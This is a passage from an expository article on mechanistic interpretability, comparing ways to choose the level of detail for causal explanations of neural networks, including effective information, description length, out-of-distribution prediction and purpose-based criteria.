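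Geiger and colleagues give a different reason for preferring short algorithms. The regularities that make a task's description short may also be the ones a good learner uses to solve it. The researchers cite evidence that both people and neural networks generalize in ways consistent with compression. If a given network does so, a short algorithm is also more likely to predict its behavior on new inputs.

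### Effective information

Erik Hoel proposed choosing the level at which interventions tell us the most about what happens next. Effective information measures this. We set the system to a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, and ask how many bits that choice gives us about the next state:

```
EI  =  H( average next-state distribution )  −  average of H( next-state distribution of each state )
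```

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. Hoel's example is a system with eight states. If the system is in any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and if it is in the eighth, it stays there.

If we pick a starting state at random, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so its entropy is 3 bits. If we know the starting state, the entropy is log2 7, or 2.81 bits, when it is one of the first seven and 0 when it is the eighth, which averages 2.46 bits. The effective information is therefore 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. If we merge the first seven states into one, called "moving", and call the eighth "still", each always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase like this causal emergence and concludes that the coarser description captures more of the system's causal structure.

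Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the uniform distribution over states doesn't come from the system. In both descriptions, an intervention affects the future only through whether the system is still. Under a uniform distribution, the fine description puts the system in the still state one time in eight, which gives a score of 0.54 bits, while the coarse description does so half the time, which gives 1 bit. If we instead set the fine system to the still state half the time and to each of the other seven states one time in 14, its score is also 1 bit. When both descriptions use the same distribution of interventions, merging states can never increase the score.

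In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel (2017) compares choosing a coarse description to sending messages through a noisy channel, where a good code uses some inputs more often than others. On this view, the coarse description is a better way to use the system. This is a reasonable defense for someone who wants to control the system, but it makes the level of detail depend on how we choose to intervene. Dewhurst (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *Causal Emergence from Effective Information*, arguing that effective information supports emergence only in an epistemic sense, as a matter of what we can know.

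Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection is that the measure can favor merging states that behave differently. Suppose the first state moves to the eighth one time in ten, while states two to seven never do. The coarse description still scores much higher (0.95 bits versus 0.52). But the effect of setting the system to "moving" is ambiguous, because it depends on whether we pick the first state. Chalupka and colleagues' rule would keep the first state separate. In Hoel's original example, where the seven states have identical effects, the two rules agree. Eberhardt and Lee also show that the result can depend on whether we drop a variable before or after merging values.

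Hoel's revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), treats the levels of a system as slices of one larger object and calculates how much each adds to the system's causal workings. The earlier version was meant to find only the single best level. The revision fits the view that several levels can matter at once, but a researcher who can give only one explanation still has to choose a level.

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) had already applied effective information to neural networks in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*. They set a layer's activations to random values and measured the effect on the next layer. Because activations are continuous, researchers using this method have to choose the range of those values. Many of the random combinations would also never occur on a real input, a problem that interchange interventions avoid.

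### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that we almost always want to know what a network will do on other inputs or after more training, as well as to explain the behavior we have already observed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variables of a high-level model help predict if a language model will answer a new question correctly.

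They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including checking a price against two bounds and choosing "Mary" over "John". For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier work and used DAS to find its variables in the network. In the name task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or second name.

The researchers' best method for predicting whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly is counterfactual simulation, which checks whether the prompt produces the variable in its usual form. Suppose the correct answer is the second name in the new prompt. The researchers copy the variable's activations from the new prompt into a run on a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly. If the model then gives the second name in the familiar prompt, the variable works as it should, and the method predicts that the model will also get the new prompt right. They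 repeat this with several familiar prompts and average the results.

To make the new inputs difficult, the researchers changed details that don't affect the correct answer. The score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Model's own confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
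|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds, in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| "Mary" or "John", with names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions, with a distractor | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests, and on average it improved on earlier methods by about 14%. It lost this advantage on some unchanged inputs. For prices in the usual format, for example, it scored 0.91 and an ordinary probe scored 0.96. Getting the 0.86 in the table also requires a rule for reading the answer out of the model's text. A version that only compares the first few tokens scored 0.62, no better than using the model's own confidence.

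These results are good evidence that variables the network uses predict correct answers more reliably than features that merely correlate with them. They are weaker evidence about the level of detail, because Huang and colleagues tested only one high-level model per task. The multiple-choice results hint that too little detail can make predictions worse. The questions cover subjects from law to algebra, but the high-level model captures only their shared format. On the unchanged questions, the causal methods did no better than the network's confidence, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the high-level model is incomplete.

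This kind of test can reject an explanation that interchange interventions can't. The trivial model has perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but its check succeeds whether the network's answer to the new prompt is right or wrong, so it can't predict which answers are right and scores 0.5.

Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real variables. Variables with higher IIA generally predicted better, but some in early layers had high IIA and still predicted poorly. They suggest the network computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. When two candidates have similar IIA, they recommend choosing the one that predicts better.

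We can't use prediction to choose between two exact algorithms that give the same answer on every input. The result of a prediction test also depends on which new inputs we try. For example, the map that made a sentence's topic control its sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B still worked on new nouns and adjectives, although the model almost certainly doesn't compute sentiment that way.

### Choosing by purpose

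The level of detail people need can depend on what they want from an explanation. Someone who wants to control the adder's output only has to set the total, so the whole sum is detailed enough. If z is a person's age and the output helps decide on a loan, an auditor who wants to know whether age affects the decision needs a description that keeps z separate. Someone who wants to compare the adder with a network that stores only x + y and z needs a description that fits both, and the most detailed one is x + y with z.

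Kinney and Watson turn this idea into a rule. They assign a number to how much an agent values each combination of action and outcome, then calculate the expected value of each action. The rule merges two actions if both are the best available or if neither is. In their smoking example, not smoking has an expected value of 1,947, smoking Marlboro 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729, so the rule merges smoking Marlboro with smoking other brands. It keeps dying before 50 separate from living to 90, because the agent values those outcomes very differently.

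This rule fixes both problems in the table of smoking habits, but it sorts actions into at most two groups, the best ones and all the others, however much the others differ. The grouping also depends on which actions are available. For someone who can't quit, Marlboro would be the best option, so the two kinds of smoker would be in separate groups again, even though the effects of smoking haven't changed.

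The purpose also determines what evidence a researcher needs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. To find out whether a layer's activations reveal that the model will refuse, a probe is enough. To make the model refuse, we have to change the activations and check whether it does. To find out what would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it answered, we need evidence about that request, and an average over many requests isn't enough. Joshi and colleagues think many interpretability claims fail on new inputs because researchers use evidence for one of these questions to answer another.

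Some researchers go further and judge interpretability methods only by how well they work on measurable tasks. Joshi and colleagues consider this useful but incomplete, because we can't tell from a method's success on one task when it will work on others.

### Do the reasons agree on one network?

The adder is simple enough to compare effective information and description length, again with inputs from 1 to 10. To measure effective information, we can set an algorithm's hidden variables at random and count how many bits the choice gives us about the output. To measure description length, we can count the bits needed to write every rule as a table for a reader who doesn't know how to add. A table for adding three numbers at once has 1,000 entries, each one of 28 possible sums, and takes 4,807 bits. Adding two numbers first and then the third takes two smaller tables, with 100 and 190 entries,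 or 1,338 bits together.

| Reason | Choice for the adder |
|---|---|
| Theory of the task, if people add from left to right | x + y, then z |
| Coarsest partition, with the whole hidden layer as the cause | The whole sum |
| Shortest description, for a reader who needs tables | Any two numbers first, with a three-way tie |
| Effective information | The whole sum (4.81 bits, against 4.62 for x + y with z, and 4.35 for three separate numbers) |
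| Answers on new inputs | No preference, since every algorithm is exact |
| Purpose, if we need to know the role of z | Any description that keeps z separate |

So the reasons favor different models even for a network with three hidden units. Two of them favor the trivial model, from which we learn nothing about how the layer is organized. The preference for x + y in the first row comes from how people add and has no basis in the network. The result for description length could also reverse for a reader who already knows how to add, because "x + y + z" is shorter than any algorithm with an intermediate step.

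Different ways of justifying a level of detail lead to the same choice more often when a system has a clear structure. In Hoel's eight-state example, choosing the coarsest partition and maximizing effective information both lead to merging the first seven states. A theory of the task and a search for short descriptions could also lead to the same account of a network that has learned an efficient algorithm, as Geiger and colleagues expect. But researchers would have to check for agreement in each case.

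### Stating the choice in advance

Several recent papers recommend that researchers treat the level of detail as part of what they are testing. Hu and colleagues recommend testing the levels above and below the chosen one, and checking at which level the explanation stays the same across training runs and tasks. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant while the parts that carried it out changed. That would favor describing the algorithm without naming particular attention heads. They also accept that such checks may show that several levels capture different parts of a mechanism.

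Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they want to measure, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar proposal. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to them. Interpretability methods can likewise find convincing explanations in networks with random weights. The paper therefore recommends repeating an analysis on altered networks, such as ones with some weights randomized. About 20 of these are enough for a basic statistical test.

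The paper also asks researchers to declare which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. With IIA, the questions are interchange interventions and each answer counts as right or wrong. The paper holds that no choice is correct regardless of purpose, but that once researchers have made one, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. Researchers can still make choices that favor their preferred explanation, but declaring them lets readers see, for example, that a study considered only four algorithms.

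Even then, there may be no single best explanation. Suppose we require an explanation of the adder to predict the result of every interchange intervention it can represent, and to have exactly two hidden variables, each the sum of one or more inputs. Three algorithms meet these requirements, one adding x and y first, one adding y and z first, and one adding x and z first. They are equally simple, and swapping the inputs turns one into another, so a preference for simplicity can't separate them. The paper recommends reporting the whole set in such cases, which here means all three.
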